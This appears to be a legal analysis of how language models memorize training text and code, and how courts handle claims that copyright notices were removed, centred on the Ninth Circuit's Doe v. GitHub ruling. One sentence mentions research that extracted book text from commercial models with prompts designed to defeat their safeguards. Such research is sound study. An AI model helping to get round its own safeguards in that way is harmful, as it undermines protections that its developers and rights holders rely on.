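The top row is realistic for some texts. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download, has more than a 95% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* exactly when given the previous 50. This holds throughout the book.

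Random sampling is less likely to reproduce a longer passage exactly. If each 50-token block has a 95% chance of being reproduced, the chance is about 36% for a 1,000-token passage and practically zero for a 100,000-token book. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, reproduces the whole book if the book's next token is always the model's top choice, whether that token's probability is 99.9% or 60%.

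Cooper, Lemley and their coauthors used a related method called beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. They generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book from a short snippet of its opening. The copy scored 99.2% on simple measures of textual similarity to the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American usage.

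The same method failed on *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel that was also in Llama's training data. Given the first few sentences, the model wrote a different story. It named the hero, James Stark, although the prompt did not name him, so it had learned something about the book even though this method could not recover the text. The other Meta models that the researchers tested had memorized less of the Harry Potter book. Memorization therefore has to be tested for each work and each model.

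### Telling memorization from good prediction

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test. Researchers take a 100-token sequence from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and compare its continuation with the other 50. Most earlier studies counted only exact matches. Lemley and Cooper say this misses many outputs that differ from the source by little more than punctuation.

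A match between a model's output and existing code doesn't always mean the model memorized that code. The "isPrime" function in the programmers' complaint was short and conventional enough that a model might write it without having memorized any particular source. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate an earlier finding that models can sometimes complete a text verbatim even though that exact text was never in their training data. The researchers chose 1,000 sequences that a model could complete, removed every verbatim occurrence from the training data, and trained a new model to see which ones it could still complete. A model might complete a removed sequence because the training data still contained slightly different versions, or because the text follows an obvious pattern.

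In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a verbatim match does not by itself show memorization. They compare the probability that a model generates a training passage with the probability that it generates similar text it cannot have seen. For novels, researchers can use books in the same series published after the model was trained. Lemley and Cooper report that the chance of generating such unseen text exactly was between 10^-27 and 10^-16. A model that produces a passage from a novel once in 1,000 attempts is therefore very unlikely to be doing so by chance.

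Those figures don't apply to code. A model can often predict code it has never seen, because programming languages have strict rules and programmers follow conventions, so a test for memorized code needs its own comparison.

### How much code models can repeat

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a well-known early study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first released in 2022, found that memorization rises with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. A model with 6 billion weights reproduced 33% of the passages in a sample after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, but the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. The study estimated that the model had memorized at least 1% of its entire training data.

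Their result on prompt length is relevant to the programmers' tests, because a long stretch of Doe 1's code helps a model much more than a function's name does, and the name may be all a customer types.

Lemley and Cooper cite other estimates between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. They warn against treating any of these as a general rate, because the result depends on the model, the data and the extraction method.

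Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied code directly in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines, in five programming languages, from the training data of four open models, and used another model to select those with meaningful logic that an author might reasonably want to protect. Most of the datasets had 5,000 such functions. The researchers gave each open model a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the text before it in the file, then had the model generate the rest using greedy decoding.

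They gave the same prompts to an earlier version of each model, from before the training stage that used those functions. They counted a function as memorized only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one didn't. By this measure, the models had memorized between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions almost verbatim.

The comparison made a large difference. On one set of Python functions, the later version of the model OLMo-3-32B produced near-verbatim completions 1.6% of the time, but the earlier version already did so 1.2% of the time. The earlier version may have been predicting conventional code, or it may have memorized near-identical code from other sources. If it had memorized the code, the published rates are too low, because the method leaves that memorization out.

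Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had rewritten. They had AI coding agents run the original and generated versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions were written differently from the original but behaved the same way on at least 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version of the model failed to reproduce that behavior. The rate was 20% to 70% higher for OLMo-3-32B than for the smaller OLMo-3 model, which has 7 billion weights.

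These results support the programmers' factual allegation that Copilot's output was more often a modification than an exact copy. They show that a model can learn the logic of particular training code and express it differently. The results help the programmers' legal case less, because copyright doesn't protect algorithms.

In another experiment, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorize license texts, documentation, data structures and even unique snippets. The researchers attributed the memorization of licenses to how often they appear in code repositories. They described the memorization rates they reported as lower bounds, since their method doesn't find everything a model has memorized.

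Models are much worse at identifying which license applies to the code they produce. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models in *LiCoEval* (2025) and found that even the best performers produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code between 0.88% and 2.01% of the time. Most of the models failed to give accurate license information, especially for copyleft licenses, which require people who distribute modified versions to keep them under the same terms. A model can therefore reproduce a license word for word without being able to match it to the right function.

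### What ordinary customers receive

Almost all of these experiments, like the programmers' own tests, used prompts taken from the training data or designed to draw it out, so they don't measure how often customers receive code repeated from that data.

GitHub's own 2021 study is old but still the most relevant evidence on ordinary use. Albert Ziegler of GitHub examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to employees during an internal trial. An automatic search found 473 that overlapped substantially with the training code. Ziegler then set aside near-duplicates, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and common ways of doing routine tasks. That left 41 cases of what he called recitation, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. A person using Copilot for Python would see one about every ten weeks.

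All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 of them in more than 100. This fits the explanation that repetition makes a passage the most likely continuation. It also weakens the argument that Copilot would probably give Doe 2's code to a customer, because the programmers said Doe 2's arrangement appeared in only one place on GitHub. They made a similar point about Doe 1 in the complaint, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted as saying that Copilot could make its suggestion only "because it ingested Doe 1's source file as training data". A rare passage is better evidence of where the model learned it, but customers are less likely to receive it.

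Ziegler's count excluded common solutions, some of which a lawyer for the programmers might want to include, and GitHub had an obvious interest in a low number. GitHub's later figure of about 1% was more than 100 times higher than Ziegler's, but it came from a different measure. Neither figure covers the larger models that programmers use now, or coding agents that work through a whole project.

Lemley and Cooper write that researchers have rarely studied how often models repeat training data when nobody is trying to make them. They cite two partial exceptions. In one, Aerni and colleagues found that up to 15% of the text from popular chatbots overlapped with passages on the internet. They counted matches as short as 50 characters, so many of the overlaps were probably stock phrases.

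Commercial products can also stop a memorized passage from reaching the customer, though not reliably. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered book text from several commercial models, in some cases only by using prompts designed to defeat the models' safeguards.

### Do the weights contain a copy in law?

The US Copyright Act requires a copy to hold the work in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A compressed music file is a copy of the song even though people can't read it directly, so the fact that a model's weights are just numbers doesn't rule out that they contain copies of code.

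Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model. If a short prompt reliably produces a whole book, as with Llama and the Harry Potter novel, they think a court would probably find a copy in the model. They see no copy in any meaningful legal sense if tens of thousands of attempts produce none of the work.

They are less sure about a work that the model produces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. They think the model probably doesn't contain a copy, because if that output were already in the model, the outputs from all the other attempts would have to be in it too, along with everything else it might ever write. In the same way, people can use Microsoft Word to produce any novel, but nobody says Word contains every novel.

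Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a good reply to this argument. A model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the memorized passage and a 1 in 100 million chance of producing each of the other outputs. That makes the memorized passage 100,000 times more likely than any one of the others, and only training on that passage can explain the difference. Microsoft Word is no more likely to produce one novel than another.

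A test based on ease of extraction also depends on the extraction method. Lemley and Cooper point out that a passage with only a 0.1% chance of appearing under random sampling may still be the most probable continuation by far, so that beam search returns it every time. The model's weights are the same under both methods. A court would have to decide which method counts, and its answer about the same model could change when someone invents a better method.

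If a model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, the model may infringe even if no customer ever sees that work, and anyone who downloads the model makes another copy. Fair use might still excuse both copies. Some US trial judges have rejected the broader argument that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because a company trained it on protected works. They didn't have to decide whether a model contains a copy of a particular work that it can repeat.

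### The German and English decisions

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results within a week. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics, and considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored only as probabilities. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026.

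In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had imported it into the country. The judge rejected this argument because "the model weights do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, as quoted by Lemley and Cooper.

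The size of Stable Diffusion makes it plausible that the model doesn't keep copies of most of its training images. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, said in 2022 that the company had squeezed two billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters of plain text. But the model could still store a few images in much more detail than the average, and researchers have extracted some training images from it.

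The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court had nine texts that the models could repeat, while the English court relied on evidence about how the model worked in general. If memorization varies from work to work, both courts may have been right about the works they considered. Their reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the English judge treated the fact that the model did not store works in the ordinary way as decisive, and the Munich judges did not.

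The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company, and held that Suno must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again treated memorization in the model as reproduction, directly contradicting *Getty*. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies. The comparison works for songs that someone can recover from the model, but it would be misleading for the rest of the training data, because a JPEG preserves a recognizable version of the whole picture.

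Higher courts may change both positions. The English Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the second week of November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, but may not rule on training. In a non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026, the court's adviser Maciej Szpunar recommended that it refuse to answer the two questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In case the judges disagreed, he added that he thought training involves reproducing protected works (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

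### Retrieving and generating

When Llama reproduces a Harry Potter novel, it predicts one token at a time, as it does when it writes something new. If the novel's actual next token has nearly all the probability at every step, predicting tokens retrieves the stored text. A court therefore can't conclude that a model has stored nothing just because it works by prediction.

This weakens the contrast with a search engine, but the programmers would still need to connect the stored code to its notice, which the research suggests would be hard. License texts are among the passages that models memorize best, but a model learns their standard wording from thousands of files by different people, and one author's name may appear in only a few.

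A model continues from the end of the prompt, so even if it had memorized a whole file with its copyright notice, it would normally omit the notice for a customer who started in the middle of the file. Similarly, someone who photocopies page 50 of a book has made a copy without the copyright page, but it would be odd to say that they removed that page.

A future plaintiff could test whether a model links an author's code to its copyright notice by giving the model only the file's header, with the author's name and license. If the model continues with that author's unusual code, it has probably memorized the two together. When a model's weights are public, an outsider can run this test and measure the probability that the model produces the code. With a commercial product such as Copilot, outsiders usually see only the output and have to estimate that probability from repeated attempts.

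The Ninth Circuit had only the complaint, not this evidence. Miller quoted the complaint's references to "statistically likely" completions and "identical copies", which are compatible because a memorized passage can be the most likely completion. The ruling is about what the programmers alleged, so studies of memorization cannot prove it wrong, and another court should not cite it as a finding that Copilot stores no code.

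The research also supports Judge Tigar's decision to give little weight to a memorization study that did not concern the programmers' own code. Llama's ability to recite one novel is almost no help in predicting whether it can recite another, and the same is probably true of files on GitHub. An author who wants to prove that a model has kept a particular piece of code has to test the model on that code.

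## Why did the court not decide on notices removed before training?

The programmers first argued on appeal that the companies had stripped the notices before training, so the Ninth Circuit treated this input theory as forfeited. They had told Judge Tigar that Copilot takes in license texts along with the code and then leaves them out of its suggestions.

### How cleaning can remove a notice

A company that trains a model on code starts by copying files in bulk. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex describes collecting 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. OpenAI then dropped files that looked machine-generated or had unusually long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. A filter like this discards whole files, so the remaining files keep their notices.

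Other cleaning steps remove text from within a file. Meta's researchers wrote in their 2023 paper on the first Llama model that they had "removed boilerplate, such as headers" from GitHub code. The header of a code file is often a copyright notice and a license. They also deleted all the text before the first section of scientific papers, which usually includes the authors' names. Google's C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages, keeps only lines that end in punctuation such as a period or a closing quotation mark, so a byline like "By Jane Smith" is removed while the article below it stays.

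Deduplication (deleting repeated material) can have the same effect. A company that finds a thousand copies of one file usually keeps only one, which may come from a user who had already deleted the author's name. Some developers also delete passages that recur across different files. License texts are obvious candidates because the same words appear in hundreds of thousands of files.

Developers have ordinary reasons for removing notices before training. Repeated license text teaches a model little about programming, and a model that has learned the text may produce it where nobody wants it, perhaps with the wrong person's name.

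Suppose the first 12 lines of a 60-line file are a comment with Doe 2's name, a copyright line and the license. An engineer writes a script that deletes any opening comment containing the word "copyright" and saves the other 48 lines. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "remove" than anything Copilot does when it answers a prompt, because the engineer started with a copy that had the notice and took it off. After the ruling, even CCIA, which supported the companies, described section 1202(b) as prohibiting the removal of CMI "from an existing copy". A claim over this deletion would probably pass Tigar's test too, whether or not the model ever repeated the code, because the 48 saved lines are identical to those in the original.

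Extracting text from a web page is a slightly less clear case, because the program leaves the page untouched and writes the article to a new file without the byline. But the program starts from a copy that has the notice, so this is much like covering a report's copyright line before photocopying it.

There is no direct evidence that anyone removed copyright notices from Copilot's training data. OpenAI's paper lists no step that deletes license headers, and the programmers alleged that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced license text, which the model must have learned from files that contained it. In the opening brief, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm accepted that the training data "originally included CMI" (copyright management information). The lawyers inferred that the companies might have stopped Copilot from producing notices by deleting them from the data, but also thought it plausible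 that the companies had designed the models to remove notices from the output.

### How the programmers lost the argument

The subject came up in 2023, at the first hearing on the companies' motions to dismiss. Tigar doubted that training could breach an attribution condition, and the programmers' lawyer answered, "Perhaps it doesn't." OpenAI (2025) quoted the transcript in its brief to the Ninth Circuit and added that the lawyer had said several times that the models ingested the licenses. The lawyer said Copilot "knows not to spit that out." Tigar later remarked that the case "is not about training."

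The lawyer's "Perhaps it doesn't" was about license terms, which are separate from the duties in section 1202(b). The statements about ingestion weakened the input theory more, because if the licenses went into the model, nobody had deleted them beforehand.

According to OpenAI, the programmers' written complaints never alleged who had removed their notices at the training stage, how, or when. In the final complaint, the programmers asked for an order requiring Copilot to include CMI with its output, but requested nothing about training. OpenAI argued that such an order could not remedy a removal during training. OpenAI also said the programmers had dropped their request for statutory damages under the DMCA. If so, the $9 billion was no longer part of the case, although the programmers had told the Ninth Circuit that billions of dollars were at stake when they asked it to hear the appeal.

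The programmers wrote on the first page of their April 2025 opening brief that the companies had copied their code in its entirety and stripped it of CMI to train Copilot. Near the end, they argued that this claim met even Tigar's requirement, because the companies had removed the notices from exact copies. OpenAI called this a "bait-and-switch".

In their *Appellants' Reply Brief*, the programmers answered that the theory had been in the complaint all along. In the strongest passage they cited, they had alleged that the companies stripped CMI after programmers uploaded the code to GitHub and before Copilot's users received it. They also quoted GitHub telling Tigar that "Plaintiffs now focus on the pre-distribution removal of CMI." Both passages are ambiguous, because "before distribution" could mean before training or just before a suggestion reaches the customer.

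The programmers said the timing of the removal did not matter to Tigar's ruling on identical copies. This is hard to accept, because their best answer to that ruling was that the notices were removed from exact copies before training. They could have made this argument when they asked Tigar to reconsider, or stated it explicitly when they rewrote their complaint.

The programmers' theory was still unclear at the February 2026 hearing. *9th Circ. Mulls DMCA Claim Against Microsoft And OpenAI* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that they urged the judges to revive their claim that the companies had stripped CMI from code and then used the code to develop Copilot's tools. But according to Courthouse News, their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, said the companies "trained these programs to ignore or remove the CMI". That describes what a model learned to do rather than the deletion of notices before training.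 GitHub's lawyer told the judges that stripping is an act and that the programmers "have to allege the mechanism by which that happens."

Miller's panel declined to consider the input theory, the claim that copyright notices were removed before training. Law360 reports that the plaintiffs had not sufficiently alerted the court to it. Appeals courts normally review only arguments that the parties made to the trial judge, which gives the judge a chance to decide them and the other side a chance to respond.

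The programmers complained that the companies had also changed their argument, first saying that a claim required identical copies and then that it required removal. The panel still decided the case on removal. An appeals court can uphold a ruling for any reason the record supports, but it rarely reverses a judge over an argument the judge never heard, so the side that won in the trial court has more freedom to change its argument.

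Because the theory was forfeited, the panel did not decide whether a company may delete copyright notices from training data. Another author can still bring that claim. *Doe v. GitHub* does not settle it for trial judges in the Ninth Circuit, although they will have to apply Miller's account of what removal means.

The day after the ruling, Anthropic filed it in another case to support its attempt to defeat music publishers' DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The ruling helps Anthropic if the publishers are complaining about notices missing from its model's output. It helps much less if they claim that someone deleted notices from copies of the lyrics before training.

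### How other judges have treated the theory

In *The Intercept v. OpenAI*, the news outlet alleged that two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, left out authors' names and copyright notices when extracting text from web pages. OpenAI had published the names of these programs, which it used for an earlier model. In February 2025, Judge Rakoff explained why he had let the removal claim against OpenAI continue. He had dismissed the claim against Microsoft because The Intercept had not alleged that Microsoft removed anything. Judge Stein dismissed removal claims against Microsoft for much the same reason in April 2025, in the suits by The New York Times and other publishers.

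The programmers cited both decisions in their reply and wrote that judges had let similar claims proceed "on much less evidence". This is doubtful for the input theory, because The Intercept had better evidence of how the notices were removed, even though the programmers had better evidence of what the model in their case produced.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors alleged that Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and removed the copyright notices before training Llama. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California let this claim continue. He thought their allegations supported a reasonable, though not particularly strong, inference that Meta wanted to stop Llama from producing notices that would reveal its training on copyrighted books.

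In June 2025, Chhabria held that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use and, for that reason, rejected the removal claim. He did not need to find that Meta had left the notices in place or that deleting them did not count as removal.

The theory also failed, for now, in a proposed class action by a Los Angeles 3D artist who accused Meta of removing CMI from art used to train AI. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in August 2026 but let the artist amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The judge ruled a month before the Ninth Circuit did, so could not have relied on Miller's reading of "remove", but the artist may have to address that reading in an amended complaint.

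### If training is fair use, what does the removal conceal?

Removing a notice violates section 1202(b) only if the person had at least reasonable grounds to know that this would help or conceal an infringement. Under section 107 of Title 17, fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". If a company uses the stripped files only for training, and the training is fair use, the missing notices conceal no infringement. Chhabria based his June ruling on this reasoning.

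The companies' argument follows the text closely. The alternative would be odd, because a company could lawfully copy all 60 lines of Doe 2's file for training without permission but would owe at least $2,500 if it left out the first 12.

The use that the company expects must be an infringement, even if authors don't have to prove that any infringement has happened. The programmers argued in their reply that they didn't need such proof because section 1202(b) is meant to prevent infringement, and *Stevens v. CoreLogic* supports them. It also doesn't help authors much that the law was unsettled when OpenAI trained Codex. If a court later holds that the training was fair use, it was fair use at the time.

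Authors have a better argument if someone else commits the infringement. The statute refers to "an infringement" and doesn't require the person who removed the notice to be the infringer. The programmers relied on this in their opening brief, which alleged that the companies' conduct would "conceal their own infringement and facilitate Copilot users' infringement." A ruling that the training was fair use would not protect a customer who used licensed code without its notice.

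But the authors would still have to satisfy *Stevens*, which requires more than a general possibility that someone will infringe. Models rarely or never repeat most files, and copyright protects short functions only weakly. The authors would also have to show that deleting the notice made a difference, since a model that continues from the middle of a file will usually omit the header anyway.

A company may also have infringed copyright in some way other than training. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in a suit against Anthropic that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. On that view, deleting copyright pages could help conceal the piracy even though the training was lawful. This argument works better for novelists than for the programmers, who had put their own code on GitHub for others to copy.

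Open-source authors face a further difficulty, because a company may not need fair use if their license already permits the copying. The GNU General Public License lets people make and run copies without conditions as long as they don't pass them on, so the company could argue that an internal training copy is licensed even without its header. But the MIT License requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". An author using that license can argue that deleting the header put the training copy outside the license, and that the copy infringes unless fair use excuses it.

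The theory's value to authors therefore depends heavily on fair use. If courts generally accept training as fair use, authors will be able to use the theory mostly alongside claims about piracy or repeated output. If courts reject fair use, the theory could be very expensive for developers, because authors can sue under it without registering their works. A company that stripped notices from 100,000 files would owe at least $250 million if each file counted as one violation.

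### What a complaint would have to allege

To put the question squarely to an appeals court, an author would need to do more than the programmers did:

1. Identify a particular work and allege facts showing that the company's copy originally had a notice. For code, this could be a file in a public repository that the company says it collected.
2. Say who removed the notice, with what tool and at what stage. Published papers and dataset documentation may be enough to start with, as they were for The Intercept. An allegation that the model learned to ignore notices would not be enough.
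3. Allege facts about intent. A script that searches for the word "copyright" is much better evidence than a filter that drops every line without a period.
4. Name the infringement that the removal would help or conceal, and explain why it was likely. If that infringement is the training itself, the author should also be ready to contest fair use.
5. Describe an injury from the removal and ask for a remedy that fits it, such as damages or an order about the training files. After the Second Circuit's decision in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, the author should also allege that the company made an unauthorized copy while removing the notice.
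6. Present the theory to the trial judge as a separate ground for liability and get a ruling on it. If the author then seeks an interlocutory appeal, the order under review should include that ruling.

Even then, an appeals court might decide the case on fair use without saying whether cleaning a dataset counts as removal. Part of the question could reach the Ninth Circuit through *Kadrey*, in which 13 authors asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal his fair use decision, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If the court heard the appeal and reversed him, his reason for rejecting the removal claim would no longer hold. If it affirmed, it could still leave open whether a developer violates section 1202(b) by deleting notices from files that its model later reproduces for customers.

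## How does the ruling bear on other lawsuits against AI companies?

The ruling gives AI companies a strong defense against claims that a model violated section 1202(b) because its output lacked an author's notice. It helps much less against claims that a company deleted notices before training, and not at all against claims of copyright infringement. The largest pending lawsuits are mainly about infringement, so the ruling will probably narrow them but not end them.

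### Where judges have to follow it

The Ninth Circuit marked the opinion for publication, which makes it binding precedent. Federal trial judges in nine western states (Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and Washington) have to follow it, even in lawsuits that began before September 16. So do later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit, until a larger panel of that court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. Judges elsewhere in the country can adopt Miller's reasoning but don't have to.

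California matters most among the nine states because many AI companies are based there and copyright owners often sue them there. The other main venue is New York, where Judge Stein is handling the copyright suits against OpenAI together. He doesn't have to apply Miller's rule even to the suits that began in California, because a judge who receives a transferred case generally follows the local appeals court on federal law. The newspapers suing OpenAI in New York can also argue the question afresh, even though OpenAI was one of the winners in *Doe v. GitHub*, because they took no part in that case.

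The ruling sets a binding rule about what a plaintiff must allege, but it doesn't settle how language models work. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit's nine states must reject a claim that copyright management information (CMI) was removed if it alleges only that a model's output resembles a work and lacks that work's CMI.

The holding on standing is binding as well, and it helps authors who cannot identify a customer who received their work.

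### *Concord v. Anthropic*

The ruling may get its first real test in a lawsuit over song lyrics. Eight music publishers, including Concord, ABKCO and several Universal companies, accuse Anthropic of training its Claude models on their lyrics without permission and of letting Claude repeat the lyrics to users. They sued in 2023, and Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California now has the case. Most of the case concerns infringement, but one count is under section 1202(b).

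Lee dismissed that count in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* in March 2025. The publishers had acknowledged that Claude sometimes gave attribution with the lyrics. According to Hussain and Gordils (2025), this undermined their claim that Anthropic had intentionally removed the attribution during training.

A month later, the publishers filed a new complaint with the kind of detail that the GitHub programmers never supplied. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) summarizes it. The publishers say that Anthropic took lyrics from large collections of scraped web pages, including Common Crawl and The Pile, and had to choose a tool for extracting the text. On one page with footnotes, an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, a tool called jusText kept all three, while another called Newspaper removed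 them. The complaint quotes a description of this removal as "a significant improvement" and alleges that Anthropic's cofounders chose Newspaper because it was better at removing CMI.

In October 2025, Lee let the count proceed. Anthropic did not dispute at that stage that it had removed CMI intentionally. It argued only that the publishers had not adequately alleged the second kind of knowledge, namely that the removal would conceal infringement. Lee inferred this knowledge from the choice of tool and from the allegation that some cofounders knew language models memorize a lot of data and repeat it.

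The removal may have an innocent explanation, since an engineer who wants clean text would see a page footer as clutter and prefer a tool that removes it, even if the copyright line goes too. In 2025, Lee had to draw inferences in the publishers' favor, but the case has since reached summary judgment, where the publishers need evidence.

The day after the Ninth Circuit ruled, Anthropic filed a notice telling Lee that the decision bore on the DMCA arguments in three sets of briefs already before her. It offered to file a short supplement, PayAuthors reports. The publishers' brief opposing Anthropic's motion dates from August 17, a month before Miller's opinion, so it does not address the ruling.

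Their best answer is their complaint's allegations about Newspaper, which amount to an input theory, the kind of claim that Miller's panel declined to consider.

The part of the count about Claude's output is harder. For purposes of the motion, Lee treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had distributed lyrics without their CMI. After Miller's ruling, the missing CMI isn't enough by itself. But the publishers argue under (b)(3) that Anthropic first stripped the notices and then knowingly distributed the lyrics without them. The programmers could have argued much the same if they had not forfeited the part about stripping the notices.

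Anthropic can reply by citing Miller's statement that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information. That description fits poorly when Claude recites a well-known song word for word. But the publishers also face a difficulty, because popular lyrics appear on many websites, and some of those pages probably never named the songwriter. If Claude learned a song from one of them, Anthropic removed nothing from that copy.

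Lee heard argument on October 21, 2026, but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She appeared open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, and said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

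Lee may decide the DMCA count on fair use grounds before she applies Miller's opinion. When she let the count continue, she relied on Judge Chhabria's March 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*. By then, Chhabria had rejected the removal claim in that case because he found the training to be fair use. If Lee also finds Anthropic's training to be fair use, the publishers will have to argue that the removal concealed infringing output. She might then say little or nothing about whether cleaning a dataset counts as removal.

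The DMCA count also matters less to the publishers than it did to the programmers. The publishers are asking Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed 499 lyric works. If each work counted as one violation of section 1202, the statutory damages would be between about $1.2 million and $12.5 million. Statutory damages for willful infringement of the same works could reach about $75 million. The programmers had no infringement claim, so losing under section 1202 cost them most of the damages they wanted.

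The publishers brought a second suit in January 2026 over 20,517 works, accusing Anthropic and two of its founders of downloading books of lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries. In August, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the CMI claim and the part of the infringement claim about Claude's output, as PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) explains. Anthropic said the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the works. It did not ask the court to dismiss the infringement claim over the downloading.

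A judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early November but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Any amended CMI claim will have to satisfy Miller's rule. The publishers can probably do that by repeating their allegations about Newspaper, if they can connect that tool to the downloaded books. But Newspaper extracts text from web pages, not scanned songbooks, so they may need a different explanation for the missing notices.

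### The newspapers' cases in New York

The New York Times, the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the publisher Ziff Davis are all suing OpenAI before Judge Stein in the Southern District of New York, and some of them have also sued Microsoft. Their claims about notices are mostly that OpenAI removed bylines and copyright lines before training. The judges had already dismissed the removal claims against Microsoft. The Times has also complained that CMI is missing from output.

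*Doe v. GitHub* helps OpenAI on that last point if Stein finds it persuasive. A ChatGPT answer that reproduces a memorized article is similar to a Copilot suggestion that reproduces a function. The Second Circuit has not decided whether leaving out a notice counts as removing it, and its December 4 decision in *Raw Story* was about standing.

Some of the products in these cases work differently from Copilot as the programmers described it. The Times also sued over tools that look up articles on the web and summarize them. If such a tool pastes in three paragraphs and drops the byline, the newspaper can point to an existing copy that the byline was removed from, as with a coding agent that copies a function from a repository. A reworded summary would still be new text, with nothing removed from it.

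For now, the parties in New York are mostly fighting about fair use. The Justice Department filed a statement on that question on September 1, and the publishers asked the court to give it no weight, saying that it ignored the evidence and the Copyright Office's views, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026). *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that courts should judge how transformative a model is by its output "under realistic conditions". GitHub made a similar point about the programmers' prompts. If Stein accepts this argument, examples extracted with unusual prompts will count for less in infringement cases too.

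### Visual artists

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued the makers of image generators in the Northern District of California. Judge William Orrick dismissed their DMCA claims in August 2024, following Tigar's view that section 1202(b) requires identical copies. Miller's opinion eliminated that ground for dismissal but provided another. An image model that generates a picture in an artist's style has not removed a signature from an existing work, so the artists would probably lose the same claims today if they relied on output alone.

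The 3D artist suing Meta over its training data is in a better position because an amended complaint could describe who deleted what from which files.

In its US litigation against Stability AI, Getty Images complained instead that the model had put distorted versions of Getty's watermark on generated pictures. This is a claim of false copyright management information under section 1202(a), which does not require anything to have been removed. *Doe v. GitHub* therefore gives an AI company a defense when its model leaves out the right name, but not when it adds a wrong one. A company worried about both risks might prefer a model that never produces names or notices, although the programmers wanted them included.

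| Case | Court | Claim about notices | Status | Effect of *Doe v. GitHub* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, first suit | Northern District of California | Tool stripped CMI from lyrics before training; Claude repeats lyrics without it | Summary judgment argued in October 2026 | Binding; helps Anthropic on output, much less on training |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, second suit | Northern District of California | Removal of CMI, alongside piracy claims over 20,517 works | Judge dismissed claims in November 2026 and allowed amendment | Binding; publishers must allege facts showing removal |
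| News publishers v. OpenAI | Southern District of New York | CMI removed before training; some complaints about output | Pending | Persuasive only; may help on output from memory |
| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* | Southern District of New York | CMI removed before training | Second Circuit revived it on December 4, 2026 | Little |
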